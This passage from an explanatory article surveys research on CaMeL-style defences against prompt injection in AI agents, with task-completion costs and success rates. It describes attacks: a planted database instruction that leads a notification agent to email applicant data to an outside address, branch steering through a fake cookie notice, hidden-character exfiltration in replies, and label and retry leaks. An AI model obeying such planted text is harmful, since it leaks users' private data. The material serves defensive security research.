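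Fixed plans are harder still to write for agents that work through screenshots and clicks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner had to prepare for anything that might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. At best, the agents kept 57 per cent of the performance leading models had without the restriction.

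### What the labels cost

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL, with its data policies switched on, on the original AgentDojo. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Of the remaining tasks, 22 failed because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix.

Of the remaining 26 tasks, CaMeL's policies and the researchers' own system, CaMeLoT, both blocked 17. CaMeLoT completed the other nine, and the researchers attribute most such differences between the two systems to CaMeL's checks on who may read a resource. The policies may therefore have blocked up to 27 per cent of the tasks, all of them harmless. CaMeL's total effect on task completion is unknown here, because there is no result for Haiku without it.

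Someone also has to write the policies and labelling rules. For AgentDojo's four groups of tools, Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for tools that change something and 46 tools whose outputs need labels. Some labels depend on who wrote the data. A calendar event's description, for example, is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if a colleague did. The planner also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because it writes code for results it never sees. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool in both benchmarks, though a company would have to do this only once per tool.

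CaMeLoT moves some of the checks to before the program runs. It turns the program into a diagram of possible steps, and a standard verification tool searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. The rules can cover a whole sequence, so an operator could write

AG(publish ⇒ ¬ env_copied)

which means that on every path, at every step, the program never publishes after copying `.env`. CaMeLoT would reject the developer's program before it copied anything, and the planner could then propose another. But CaMeLoT can't know in advance whether the file will contain a key, so the rule would block the harmless push too. The researchers leave questions about who may read a value to CaMeL's checks at run time.

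### Agents that are secure only one at a time

The composition problem also arises when agents that each run CaMeL work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications. They asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

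The first two agents treated the entry as data, as CaMeL requires. The orchestrator then put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated everything in the instruction, including the planted text, as its user's words, and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the outside address.

The researchers prove that this weakness is general. Untrusted text can reach a planner in any system of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool. If the agent with that tool can call a second agent, a user can ask it to put the result into the second agent's instructions. If it can't call other agents but another agent can call it, the calling agent can call it twice and put the first result into the instructions for the second call.

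Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two separate arguments, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the data by name but can't read it. On average across the five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without a defence, so the benefit appeared mainly in older models, which also had the largest drop in tasks completed. For GPT-4.1, the share of successful attacks fell from 36.1 per cent to zero.

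### Leaks that get past the labels

A fixed plan can contain branches, and an attacker may be able to choose which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Data policies do little to prevent this, because the effect of a click is hard to predict.

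Permitted messages can also carry hidden data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that replies to an attacker's email. A planted instruction could make the model that drafts the reply encode private information in characters that don't appear on screen, so a person approving the reply wouldn't see it. Reader labels can stop this if they mark the information as private and a policy checks the recipient, but plan-then-execute alone can't.

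CaMeL's interpreter can also give a value the wrong label. Suppose a program sets `large_deal` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a confidential contract is worth more than a million dollars. Otherwise, the second assignment never runs, and `large_deal` can keep its original public label. Anyone who reads it can then infer that the contract is worth a million dollars or less. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, which could also let untrusted data into an instruction.

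Retries can also leak information. CaMeL can try again after a policy stops a program, and whether the policy stops it may depend on private data. Someone who observes the failures over several attempts may be able to work out part of that data. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by never retrying a failed program, so a failed task stays unfinished until the user asks again.
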